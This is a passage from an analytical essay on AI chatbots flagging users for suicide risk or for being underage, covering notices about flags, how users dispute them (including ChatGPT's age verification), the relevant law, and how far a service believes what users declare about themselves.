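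Yarborough and colleagues answer the worry about suicidal thoughts with a review of earlier research, which found that talking about suicide may reduce such thoughts rather than increase them. This finding is less reassuring about flags than about questions, because a patient who is asked "Are you thinking about suicide?" can describe his own state, while one who is told "our model has picked you out" has to respond to someone else's description of him.

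The fear of coercion is different, because not telling patients that they have been flagged doesn't relieve it for long. Once patients know that a hospital scans their records, those who have had police come to their home will wonder what a flag leads to, whether or not they have been flagged. A plain, truthful statement of what the service will and won't do would help them.

People can also learn from a notice which signals to avoid. This is a good reason not to publish a detector's full list of signals and thresholds. It is a weaker reason not to tell a user which of her own remarks set off a flag, because one remark reveals much less than the rule behind it. Staying silent also did not keep the triggers for ChatGPT's routing secret for long.

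### How people react when someone contacts them

REACH VET should be the best source of evidence, because VA policy is to contact flagged patients. Each month the model uses 61 variables, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses and emergency visits, to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest risk. A clinician then reviews each patient's care and contacts them. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* associates the programme with a 5% lower probability of a documented suicide attempt over the following six months.

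This doesn't show that telling veterans they were flagged helps, because the programme combines a review of treatment with a phone call, and the call may not mention the model. The VA recommended that clinicians explain the flag unless there was a reason not to. At one facility, where the model had identified more than 300 patients, only 7% of clinicians told the veteran about the flag. The others may have feared the reaction. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that veterans' responses to being contacted ranged from thanks to "Leave me alone!"

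More systematic evidence comes from a survey that Yarborough and colleagues cite. It asked 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward to imagine getting such a call and to rate three scripts for it:

- The VA's standard script states that risk factors in the veteran's record indicate an elevated risk of hospitalisation or of death from illness or suicide, and offers help.
- A more statistical script calls the result a screening and adds that in most cases it doesn't apply to the person concerned.
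- A more collaborative script names the factors in the veteran's own record and asks for the veteran's ideas about lowering the risk.

Most veterans rated all three scripts as caring and helpful. When asked about their favourite, 78% disagreed that the conversation would leave them feeling hopeless, and seven people agreed. The collaborative script was the most popular, chosen by 42%, though its lead could be due to chance. Veterans understood it significantly better than the statistical script.

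These results are evidence against the idea that learning of a flag usually deeply distresses people. But participants only imagined the call, and asking them about the script they liked best was bound to produce more positive answers. The seven who expected to feel hopeless should also count for more than their small number, because a service can't tell in advance who will react that way.

The interviews by Yarborough and colleagues give limited evidence of how people react to being told they have been flagged. Forty of the 62 patients came from two sites that were already trying out a risk model, and very few of these patients recalled feeling anxious when a clinician raised the subject of suicide. But both sites had chosen not to mention the model, and most of the patients did not know that software had prompted the question. They also often knew the clinician already.

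*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot called Sona. Before a screening questionnaire, the app told participants that a member of the care team would contact them if their answers raised concern. Anyone who reported suicidal thoughts immediately saw a pop-up that said the care team would contact them and gave crisis numbers. On average, a clinician first tried to call about 11 minutes later. In the study's second phase, the team also searched conversations for signs of suicidal thinking.

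Seven participants gave interviews afterwards. They liked hearing from a person, including some who didn't think they needed the call, but it surprised several of them, even some who remembered the warning. One had expected an automated message at most. The interviewees were volunteers, each paid 50 dollars, and the researchers have ties to a digital therapeutics company, so the praise deserves somewhat less weight. The reports of surprise are more credible because they don't make the product look better.

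The clinicians never reached 99 of the 172 people who set off an alert in the second phase. Of these, 55 later had at least one more conversation with Sona. The experience may have driven away some of the other 44, or they may have lost interest, as people in online studies often do.

None of this research compares flagged people who learned of their flag with similar people who didn't. Until someone does, the case for telling users has to rest mainly on what they lose when they aren't told. The findings give a service reason to word its notices carefully and watch for bad reactions, but they don't justify routinely hiding flags from users.

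### Before, during or after

Warning users before they are flagged lets them decide what to confide and whom to name as an emergency contact, but people forget the warning or don't believe it. One of Sona's users suggested a page at sign-up, separate from the terms of service, saying plainly "we might call you if we think it's necessary". That would probably help, but someone who signs up in good spirits still won't be thinking about the message on a bad night months later.

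Users can best dispute a safeguard if they are told about it while it is acting. If the widow sees straight away that a different model wrote the reply, she can explain herself in her next message, while she still remembers what she meant. For a mild, brief measure such as routing, a one-line notice beside the reply seems enough.

Services need to warn users before taking serious measures. Another Sona user wasn't comfortable giving emergency contact numbers to "a person who called me out of the blue" and thought more warning would have helped. If a service plans to alert a relative, a warning also gives the user a last chance to say that the service has misunderstood, or that this relative is the cause of the trouble.

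The exception is when the warning itself would be dangerous, for instance because someone with a plan might carry it out before help arrived. The service can then act first and explain once the danger has passed. It needs a deadline for explaining, because otherwise it could easily never do so.

### Two wordings of one notice

Suppose that the service has routed the widow's message about dinner to a more cautious model. It could state a diagnosis:

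> Our system has identified you as being at risk of suicide. Please call this number.

Or it could state what it changed and why:

> A more cautious model wrote this reply. You said you no longer see the point of cooking dinner, and our software can't determine whether you are thinking about suicide. The change affects only this reply, and we haven't told anyone. If we have misread you, you can say so here.

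| | Diagnosis | Change and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about her | She is at risk of suicide | The software couldn't rule it out |
| Evidence | None | The remark about dinner |
| Consequences | None stated | A different model for one reply, and no alert to anyone |
| How she can respond | Call the number | Correct the service |
| What someone reading over her shoulder learns | The service thinks she is suicidal | The service suspects it might be so, and what she said |

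A detector's output is usually not enough evidence to tell users that they are in crisis. In the second phase of the Sona study, clinicians completed 71 assessments after alerts. Thirty were negative, 40 found some risk but no current thoughts of suicide, and one found current thoughts of suicide. A pop-up announcing an acute crisis would have been wrong for nearly everyone assessed, though people whom the clinicians couldn't reach may have been worse off.

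The VA's wording is more careful. Its director of suicide prevention told Government Executive that the calls have no script but might begin "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide at the present time", after which the caller offers resources and asks for the veteran's views. "Elevated risk" is accurate, since the VA's researchers found that patients in the flagged group die by suicide at 39 times the rate of VA patients generally. They also expected about 89 suicides in a year among the roughly 6,500 veterans flagged each month, which means that around 72 in every 73 would not die by suicide in that year. A pop-up's wording has to be right the first time, because there is no clinician on the phone to explain this or hear how the user takes it.

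The second wording also shows more respect for what the widow knows about herself. "Our software can't tell" implies that she may be able to, and it gives her a specific claim to answer. A softer notice that mentioned a cautious model but left out suicide would spare her feelings, but she couldn't dispute a suspicion that nobody had stated.

The notice does expose more of what she wrote. That hardly matters inside the chat, where her own message is just above it, but it would matter in an email or on the screen of a locked phone that her daughter might pick up. In those places the service could write "We changed how we answered you. Open the chat to see why", and give the rest in the chat.

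The notice also has to give the real reason for the flag. Milano and Prunkl describe a rejected job applicant who accepts the plausible explanation that he lacks some qualification, when statistics would show that the hiring policy disadvantages people like him. A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the notice should draw on the detector's record of what triggered the flag. If there is no such record, a vague reason such as "something in this conversation" is more honest than a specific guess.

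### Who speaks, and to whom

Patients interviewed by Yarborough and colleagues strongly preferred to hear about suicide risk from a therapist or counsellor they already knew. They cared most that the person was trained in such conversations. Fifty of the 62 patients accepted the idea of a health system contacting people at risk. Some liked email because it gave them time to think before answering.

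Most chatbot users have no such therapist. When a reply is routed, a short notice from the company, separate from the chatbot's own words, would show who made the decision. If the chatbot told the widow itself, she might feel that a confidant had been assessing her, although she could reply to it. When the consequences are serious, a trained person should tell her. She should also get a written notice, because the Sona clinicians reached fewer than half of the people they tried to contact.

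Samaritans Radar alerted other people to a user's worrying tweets without telling the user. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched the free web application on 29 October 2014. Anyone on Twitter could sign up, and Radar would search the tweets of the accounts they followed for certain words and phrases suggesting that the author might be struggling to cope (Samaritans, 2014). It then emailed them a link to any worrying tweet, with advice on offering support, to give them a second chance to see a tweet they might have missed.

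Nobody notified the people whose tweets Radar searched or asked for their consent. Many of the objections came from Twitter users with mental health problems. A blogger quoted by Responsible Data asked readers to imagine a stalker who followed them and received an alert whenever they tweeted about a crisis at three in the morning. Others felt they would have to censor themselves in a place where they had found support. Some people in the charity sector praised Samaritans for trying something new, but the charity suspended Radar after nine days, on 7 November. It apologised a week later and closed Radar permanently in March 2015. Samaritans says it also deleted all the associated data.

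Followers could already read the tweets, but Radar also sent them a judgement about the author's state of mind, at a time when the author was likely to be most vulnerable. Someone who had only been quoting a sad song had no chance to say so before a follower got the email.

Notifying the authors would have given them that chance, and they could have blocked a follower they were afraid of. But an author who didn't know which followers had signed up couldn't have known whom to block. Notification might also have spread the self-censorship by regularly reminding people that software was scanning their tweets. Authors needed both notice of the alerts and a say in who received them.

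OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature provides both. The warning is useful even though users choose the contact themselves. A woman who named her sister in January may have fallen out with her by June, and she can only say so if she knows a message is about to go out.

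## Disputing a flag

The late-night subscriber, who is 34, now knows that ChatGPT has classified him as a teenager. To get the adult version back, he has to submit proof of his age, use the teen version while someone checks the proof, and hope that the correction lasts. This is about the easiest kind of flag to dispute, because he knows his age and has a passport that proves it.

### How an adult gets out of ChatGPT's teen version

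The software that misjudged him uses data about his habits. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the launch on 20 January, lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's current help page adds the general topics a user talks about. All of these data may be accurate in his case. He does use ChatGPT at two in the morning, but the software infers the wrong age from it.

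To correct it, he goes through these steps:

1. He gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT inviting him to verify his age. His account settings also show which age category he is in, though he can't edit his date of birth there.
2. He opens the verification page, which passes him to Persona, an outside company that checks identities.
3. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. The ID must show his full name, his date of birth and a clear photo, but he may cover the ID number.
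4. Persona sends OpenAI his date of birth or an estimate of his age. It doesn't pass on the images, and it deletes them within seven days of the check.
5. If Persona confirms that he is at least 18, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, which may take a short time.

His account stays active during the dispute, with the teen limits on and no advertisements. That seems fair, as long as the dispute is quick and he loses little in the meantime.

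A user who successfully disputes the flag gets their old version back. OpenAI also stops predicting the age of a verified account, so chatting late at night in future can't undo the correction. The process does not remove the record of when the user chats and what about, which was accurate even though the age prediction was wrong.

The weak point of the process is that some users may be unable to use it. At launch, OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. Its help page now opens with a warning that availability varies by account, and that a fault in the phone app shows some people a "Verify age" option they can't use. OpenAI also tells adults who are moved out of the adult version by a new prediction that they can verify at any time. Everyone else has to check whether the option is there, and OpenAI doesn't explain what makes an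 account ineligible.

Persona's page may therefore never open for an adult who has been in the teen version since the first day. He can email an address for questions and objections, but OpenAI sets no deadline for answering. OpenAI also describes no further appeal for a 19-year-old whose face Persona judges to be 16. She may be able to try again with an ID, if she has one and her country's version of the check accepts it.

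### Who has to prove what

OpenAI defaults to the teen version when the evidence of a user's age is inconclusive, which puts the burden of proof on adults. This is defensible because an adult can easily produce a passport that OpenAI has no way of obtaining itself, and because treating a 13-year-old as an adult will often do more harm than treating an adult as a 13-year-old. These reasons hold only if the adult has an identity document and the restrictions are mild.

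Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. A service that separates the two can accept weak evidence to start a review but require strong evidence to reverse the decision. For example, if a user writes "I'm 34, and I work nights", that could be enough for a member of staff to review the flag. The staff member might then ask for proof, or might see from years of account history that none is needed.

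In ChatGPT's process, a subscriber's statement that the flag is wrong has no effect, and passing Persona's check both opens and settles the dispute. This is cheap to run and consistent, and a human reviewer might well have less to go on than Persona does. But it leaves no option for someone with good evidence that the check doesn't accept, such as a woman who often writes about her two grown-up children but has no current ID.

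According to Huang and Grote, the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it, while the company that runs the system has to show that it is reliable in general. So OpenAI could publish excellent figures for its age predictions and still give a subscriber nothing he could use to dispute his own. If he won his dispute anyway, that wouldn't show whether the software is generally reliable.

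### What someone needs to know to object

The subscriber can win without knowing how the software works, because a passport proves its conclusion wrong whatever the reasoning was. Most people who dispute an automated decision have no such proof. They have to challenge the reasoning, so they need to know something about it.

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked, or at least reviewed. They test one popular kind of information, the counterfactual explanation, against this definition. A counterfactual explanation describes how the result would have changed if some fact about the person had been different, for example, "If you had mostly used ChatGPT before midnight, we would have treated you as an adult."

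The sentence is easy to understand, and a company can produce it without revealing how its model works. But it mainly offers what Huang and Grote call recourse, a way to get a different result next time. For the subscriber, that would mean going to bed earlier, when he wants OpenAI to admit that it was wrong about him. A 16-year-old could also use the same explanation to avoid being flagged.

An explanation could still help a user dispute a flag if he knows a relevant fact that the software lacks. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. He is told that he wouldn't have received this rating if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so linking them to fatigue is sensible in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the link doesn't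 hold for him. A night nurse could likewise argue that her late hours aren't evidence of her age. Both need to be told which fact counted against them, and Yaojun also needs to know some medicine.

In their third, simpler case, a bank's software turns down Aisha for a mortgage because the bank has the wrong figure for her debts or income. A counterfactual explanation might reveal the error, or it might happen to mention something else. Huang and Grote suggest that the bank just show her the figures and ask whether they are right. A crisis-flag notice that quotes the widow's remark about dinner lets her check the basis for the flag in much the same way.

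For harder cases, they propose letting people put several "what if" questions to the model, because a company that chooses the explanation can choose one that is true but useless. The company would have to limit the number of questions, since someone who asked enough of them might reconstruct the model or extract private data from it. A case worker would help people choose which questions to ask. This is less far-fetched where a company already employs people to review possible alerts to relatives, though no company is going to assign a case worker to every rerouted chat message.

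Others want contestability to cover far more than the individual decision. Alfrink and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote quote, see it as protection against unaccountable, illegitimate or unjust decisions as well as mistaken ones, and as part of a continuing relationship between the people affected and the humans in control. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) builds on their idea of contestability by design. It argues that people should be able to challenge choices made during a system's development, such as what data to train it on, and should have those choices explained to them.

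The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. They focus more on the kind of procedure a person gets than on what the person must know. The procedures they describe range from precise rules to open-ended standards, and from guaranteeing only a process to also giving people substantive rights they can enforce through it. An age flag suits a precise rule with a substantive right: anyone who proves they are 18 gets the adult version. Distress has no such test, so disputes about it will always involve judgement.

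*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. The people and organisations who made them disagreed about what contestability is, but generally saw it as a way to protect individuals and as similar to challenging a human's decision.

An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, asks on what grounds anyone can contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its makers programmed it to do. OpenAI's software couldn't determine the subscriber's age with confidence, and the company's policy is to treat such users as teenagers, so in one sense the software made no mistake. Under the narrow definition he can object that he is 34, but only the broader definitions would let him challenge the policy itself.

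Huang and Grote keep the two complaints apart because they call for different information, and this seems right for a complaints form. A man who wants his account back shouldn't have to wait for a debate about child protection. But the company also needs a way to handle the second complaint. If it only hears disputes one at a time, it can correct the flags on thousands of adults without ever reconsidering the threshold that produced them.

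On either view, a right to object is worth little without information. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a 2017 court case over EVAAS, software that a Houston school district used to rate its teachers, for the principle that people need enough information to challenge a decision meaningfully. Sometimes people can work out the reason for a decision themselves. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a man called Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account because the company had a public "real name" policy at the time. A widow who notices that an AI system's replies about dinner have become cautious has no published rule that would help her work out why.

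### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fairer

Psychologists who study procedural justice have long found that people accept decisions more readily when they have a legitimate way to contest them. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) describes an early sign that this also applies to software. In a study by Lee and colleagues, people in a group task thought an algorithm's allocation was fairer if they could correct or appeal it.

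Later experiments have had different results. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on how users experience contesting social media moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of the several appeal designs they tested made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made users feel more in control. What users wrote in their appeals may help to explain this. As well as disputing the decision, they objected to the aim of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, none of which an appeal against one decision can fix.

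Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result from 267 people who read about a fictional system for approving loans. The description varied in whether the system explained its decisions, whether a human oversaw it, whether applicants could contest the outcome, and whether the stakes were low (a loan for a holiday) or high (a loan for a home). The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations made people feel better informed, and human oversight had no detectable effect on either judgement. The level of the stakes made no detectable difference.

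Participants could still rate the system poorly on whether it gave applicants a voice or influence over the outcome, even when it offered an appeal. The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Yurrita and colleagues asked people to judge a description of a procedure, where a right of appeal looks good, while Vaccaro and colleagues studied the experience of contesting an adverse decision. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differed in subject and in their questions.

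In a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues that compared types of appeal, rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type of review and its speed than to who carried it out. Yurrita and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show whether being able to appeal at all makes a decision seem fairer.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports the largest and newest of these experiments. Each of the 1,919 participants, all Americans looking for work, chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly set the systems' features, including how often each system wrongly rejected qualified people.

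| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrong rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits it for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about as much when a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified people as when it wrongly rejected 30%. If they had wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, so a more accurate system doesn't make up for the lack of a right to appeal.

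This gives some support to the idea that disputing a flag benefits people's standing as well as their records. But participants were choosing between imaginary employers, without being told how well the second look worked. They may have assumed it worked equally well in every system.

If people value an appeal just as much whatever the error rate, a company could win their approval with an appeal that almost never changes anything. User satisfaction is therefore not evidence that a disputes process corrects wrong flags.

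*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. The preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. It does not show that humans decide better. Being easy to influence is a fault when a 16-year-old is trying to charm the reviewer, but the widow needs a reviewer whose mind she can change.

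### What the law gives a flagged user

Several laws come close to giving users a right to dispute a flag, but most of them do not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* has the most precise wording. Under section 21(5)(e), as enacted, services that children are likely to use must accept complaints from users who can't get at content because a child-safety measure has assessed their age incorrectly, which is almost exactly the subscriber's complaint. The complaints procedure must be transparent and easy to use, and the provider must take appropriate action. But the section applies only to user-to-user services, broadly those on which people encounter what other users have posted. A social network with a chatbot may qualify, but a service for private chats with a machine fits the definition poorly, although features for sharing chats could bring parts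 of it within scope.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) say platforms that restrict access by age should offer more than one way to check it, so that nobody old enough is excluded for lacking a particular document or device. Platforms should also provide a way to complain about incorrect assessments. In one example, when a fictional social network called SadMedia judges users too young, it tells them "Disagree with the result? Please try again!" but only lets them repeat the same test. The Commission calls this poor practice because SadMedia offers neither a different method nor a way to challenge the result.

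The Commission has committed to applying these guidelines when it enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, but they are not binding law. Following them doesn't guarantee compliance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act requires. They cover online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and disseminate it to the public. A private chat isn't disseminated to the public, so the guidelines probably don't cover standalone chatbots, though the Commission mentions chatbots built into platforms as a growing risk to children.

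The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such limit on the type of service. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

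Each condition excludes some flags. A cautious reply or a helpline number is hardly comparable to a legal effect. Losing the adult version of a chatbot might be comparable for someone who depends on it for work, but that case would be hard to win. An alert to a relative is serious enough, but trained reviewers check OpenAI's alerts before they are sent, so the decision isn't solely automated. However, in a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. Under that reasoning, human review might not stop an alert from counting as an automated decision if the reviewer approves nearly all of them.

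The GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected may help the subscriber more, because it doesn't depend on how much the error matters. "Under 18" is a false statement about him. The widow would find this right harder to use against "may be at risk of suicide", which is an estimate and was perhaps a reasonable one.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them. It covers decisions based on systems that the Act lists as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A general chatbot's judgement that a user is young or in distress doesn't obviously fall into any of these areas. An explanation may help someone prepare a challenge, but Article 86 provides no procedure for bringing one.

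| Provision | What it offers | The subscriber's age flag | The widow's crisis flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act, section 21(5)(e) | A complaint about a wrong age assessment | Only on a user-to-user service | No |
| European Commission's guidelines | A choice of age checks and a way to complain | Only on an online platform, and as guidance | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Doubtful, because the effect may be too slight | Doubtful for a cautious reply; possible for an alert if human review is a formality |
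| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Most chatbot users can dispute a flag only if the company chooses to let them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks regulators should guarantee an impartial review, with published timelines and remedies that fix rules as well as outcomes. He also doubts that a company can earn acceptance just by copying court procedures, because users may still ask who gave it the power to judge them. A good appeal process wouldn't answer that question, but it would at least tell subscribers how long they have to wait. OpenAI provides an email address without that information.

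### What it costs to prove an age

To correct a mistaken flag, a subscriber has to give OpenAI more information than it needed to flag them. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who said he would cancel his subscription and delete his account if the company ever asked him for a selfie, and another who thought the system was a great way to force people to upload selfies. Some users suspected that OpenAI would train its models on the pictures, which the company denies.

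Disputing a flag can put a user's identity documents at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had got into the systems of a company that handled its customer support. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, which the contractor held because it used them to review appeals about age. The harm fell on people who had appealed, because users who accepted a wrong age decision had not given the contractor an ID for that purpose.

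If Persona deletes images within its seven-day limit, a similar breach should be much smaller, since a thief could take at most about a week's worth. OpenAI never holds the images, but it may hold a date of birth. TechRadar reported in January that Persona passes back only a yes or no, but OpenAI's help page now says the company receives a date of birth or an age estimate. The Commission's guidelines would not let a platform that verifies ages store anything beyond the user's age group.

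A service can confirm that someone is an adult without learning anything else about him. Under the method the European Commission favours, a separate organisation checks his age once and gives him a digital token that confirms only that he is over 18. He shows the token to the service, which never learns his name, and the issuer doesn't find out where he used it. The Commission has been testing an app that works this way, and EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets with the same function by the end of 2026.

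Tokens don't help adults without ID, because somebody has to check a document before issuing a token. Those adults can try a selfie where the service allows it, but a selfie is least likely to settle the question for those who have just turned 18, who need it most. The more a service relies on documents, the less weight it gives to their own word, and they may remain in the teen version because they can't prove their age.

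### When no document can settle it

The widow has no document she can upload to prove that she isn't suicidal tonight. A letter from her counsellor might confirm only that she wasn't suicidal last Thursday. Many bereaved people have no counsellor, and a company that collected such letters would be storing documents far more intimate than passports. If it won't withdraw a crisis flag without proof, she will never be able to get one removed, even when she is telling the truth.

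She can explain the remark that set off the flag. "I cooked for two for 31 years and I can't get used to doing it for one" is more useful than "I'm not suicidal", because it accounts for the remark as well as contradicting the flag. Like Yaojun, she knows something about her own case that makes a sensible general pattern a poor guide to it. The service can't confirm her story, but it can check whether the story fits the rest of what she has written, and it shouldn't treat her denial as a symptom.

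How convincing her explanation has to be should depend on what the flag would lead to. If it would only make replies more cautious, the service can accept her explanation and return to the ordinary model, or keep a discreet helpline number on the screen in case it has misjudged her. If it would lead to an alert to her sister, the service should have to justify the alert with more than one ambiguous sentence that she has since explained, because an alert can't be undone.

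Who decides a dispute should also depend on the stakes. If she objects to one stiff reply, the chatbot can ask what she meant and act on her answer in its next message without a review, since a slower correction would be of little use. For an alert, a trained person should read her explanation alongside the original remark. Unless the danger looks immediate, the alert should wait until then. The helpline number can stay up in the meantime with little inconvenience to her.

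If the alert has already gone out, winning the dispute won't take it back. The service could offer to tell her sister that the reviewers no longer share the concern, but the choice should be hers, since a second message might only prolong the embarrassment.

For her dispute to succeed, the correction must also apply to later replies. ChatGPT takes earlier signs of distress into account, so a corrected flag can remain in the conversation as context. If she asks an hour later how many sleeping tablets are safe to take with wine, and her remark about dinner still counts as a sign of distress, the correction has done little for her. But that question would worry any sensible listener whatever she had said before, and her earlier explanation doesn't address that concern.

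Once a subscriber has proved that he is 34, OpenAI can stop checking his age, because he will never be under 18 again. A widow who was flagged for saying she sees no point in cooking dinner can't have the same permanent exemption, because she may truthfully say she is safe in March and be in danger by June. A service that believes her should stop holding that remark against her, but it should still be free to respond to something new. It should also count how often people give a harmless explanation for the same kind of remark. If most of those who say they see no point in cooking turn out to be tired, busy or newly alone, the rule that flagged them needs correcting too.

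## Declaring one's own condition

Users can tell a service about themselves before it has flagged anything. A woman recovering from anorexia might open a chat with "I'm in recovery from an eating disorder, so please don't discuss diets or calories." The late-night subscriber might write "I'm 34" before asking for help with a violent scene in his novel. A chatbot will usually try to follow the woman's request straight away, without proof. But if ChatGPT has placed the subscriber in its teen version, stating his age isn't enough to get him out, and he must pass an identity check.

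### Two directions

The subscriber's declaration would lower his protection, and someone in distress who says "I am not in danger" would lower theirs too, whereas the woman's declaration raises hers. Many services take the user's word for a declaration that raises protection but ask for more before they accept one that lowers it.

Declaring a condition can make a service more or less cautious, depending on how it uses the statement, and one statement can do both. When a widow mentions her grief and her counsellor, she gives the service a reason to drop the helpline number and also a reason to be gentle with her. A man who mentions that he has bipolar disorder may only want the chatbot to check whether a cold remedy is safe with lithium, but the service might become wary of helping him plan an expensive holiday, even though he never asked for that caution.

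OpenAI's settings mostly follow the rule. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, any adult can turn on a setting called "Reduce sensitive content" without giving a reason. But the same page says that when ChatGPT identifies a teenage account holder as 18, it automatically removes the teen protections after about a week's notice. A 17-year-old wrongly identified as an adult can select "I'm under 18", but this only opens the age check. She has to prove her age to keep the protections, and her parents can't do it for her. If she has no ID and the selfie check wrongly classifies her as an adult, she can still turn on "Reduce sensitive content", but this restores only some of the teen protections.

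OpenAI gives no reason for this. Teen accounts carry no advertisements, so some adults might claim to be 17 to avoid them. An adult who poses as a child on a social network may be trying to reach children, but a private chat with an AI gives no access to them. Protecting 17-year-olds seems worth losing some advertising revenue, and OpenAI could safely take the word of users who say they are 17.

### Why a service might believe one and not the other

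The usual defence of the rule is that the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. Suppose that a share p of the people who make a certain declaration are telling the truth. If the service accepts the declaration, each truthful user gains G, and each untruthful one causes a loss L, to themselves or someone else. Accepting does more good than harm when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as

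p > L / (L + G).

Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that giving a child the adult version does ten times as much harm as keeping an adult in the teen version. The service should then accept "I'm an adult" only if more than 10 in 11 (about 91%) of the people who say it are telling the truth. For a request to avoid diets, suppose instead that wrongly refusing does ten times as much harm as wrongly accepting, because calorie talk could set back someone in recovery, while a person who didn't need the restriction would only miss some recipes. The service should then accept the request even if only 1 in 10 of the people making it needs it.

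Users are probably also less truthful when they say they are adults than when they say they are in recovery. A 16-year-old has an obvious reason to say that he is 19, whereas hardly anyone gains by pretending to be in recovery. Someone who says by mistake that they are in recovery can withdraw the statement, but a child who has got into the adult version has no wish to correct the error.

This is a good argument for checking ages where the stakes are high, but a weaker one for the general rule, because L and G depend on the particular safeguard as well as the direction of the declaration. For instance, returning to the ordinary model on the widow's word risks little and lets her write her letters without interruption, so even a fairly low share of truthful users is enough. The same calculation would require a much higher share if someone had described a plan to kill himself an hour earlier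 and now said he was fine.

### Believed only when they call themselves weak

Under the rule, a service responds to only some of what users say about themselves. If the widow writes that she can't cope, the service changes how it treats her at once, but it changes nothing if she writes that she is coping. Over a few months she may learn that she gets a response only by describing herself as ill. The service would also build up a lopsided picture of her, because it would act on every admission of weakness and disregard every report of strength.

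One reply is that the service takes neither kind of declaration as true. It does what the woman in recovery asks because she has asked, much as a waiter leaves out the nuts without demanding an allergist's letter. This is somewhat less insulting, because nobody has decided that people are credible only about their failings. But it also means that granting her request doesn't treat her as a reliable source about herself, since the service would have done the same if it had judged her claim false.

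A second reply is that the rule depends on the harms of error, not on who is speaking. A surgeon who says she is fine is treated the same as a widow who says so, and without prejudice there is no testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. That is true if the company estimates the harms fairly, but it has reasons not to. It may face a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation if its chatbot accepts a false "I'm fine" and the user dies, but it gets only a few irritated forum posts if the chatbot ignores a thousand true ones. A company that learns about L from its lawyers and hardly hears about G will set too high a threshold for believing anyone who says they are well.

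A better reply would be to change the rule so that a declaration counts for something without settling the matter. Under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, for example, a stated age could start a review without unlocking the adult version. Users would then see that their statements have an effect in both directions, though not always the full effect they want.

The argument also assumes that accepting a declaration of weakness does almost no harm. That depends on how chatbots respond once a user has disclosed a condition, and the experiments described below suggest that the harm can be considerable.

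### What the law makes of a stated age

Lawmakers have thought most about declarations of age. The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors define self-declaration as users giving their age or date of birth, or clicking a button to confirm that they are over a certain age. The Commission doesn't consider this an appropriate way to check ages, because it is inaccurate and children can easily get round it. Where the risks are low enough, the guidelines leave room for a platform to use self-declaration or have no age restriction.

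The same guidelines give a stated age more weight when it is a child's. If the ages a platform collects at registration show that some users are minors, the platform should be aware of this and can't claim that the rules protecting minors don't apply. But a date of birth that makes a user 19 doesn't release the platform from checking his age.

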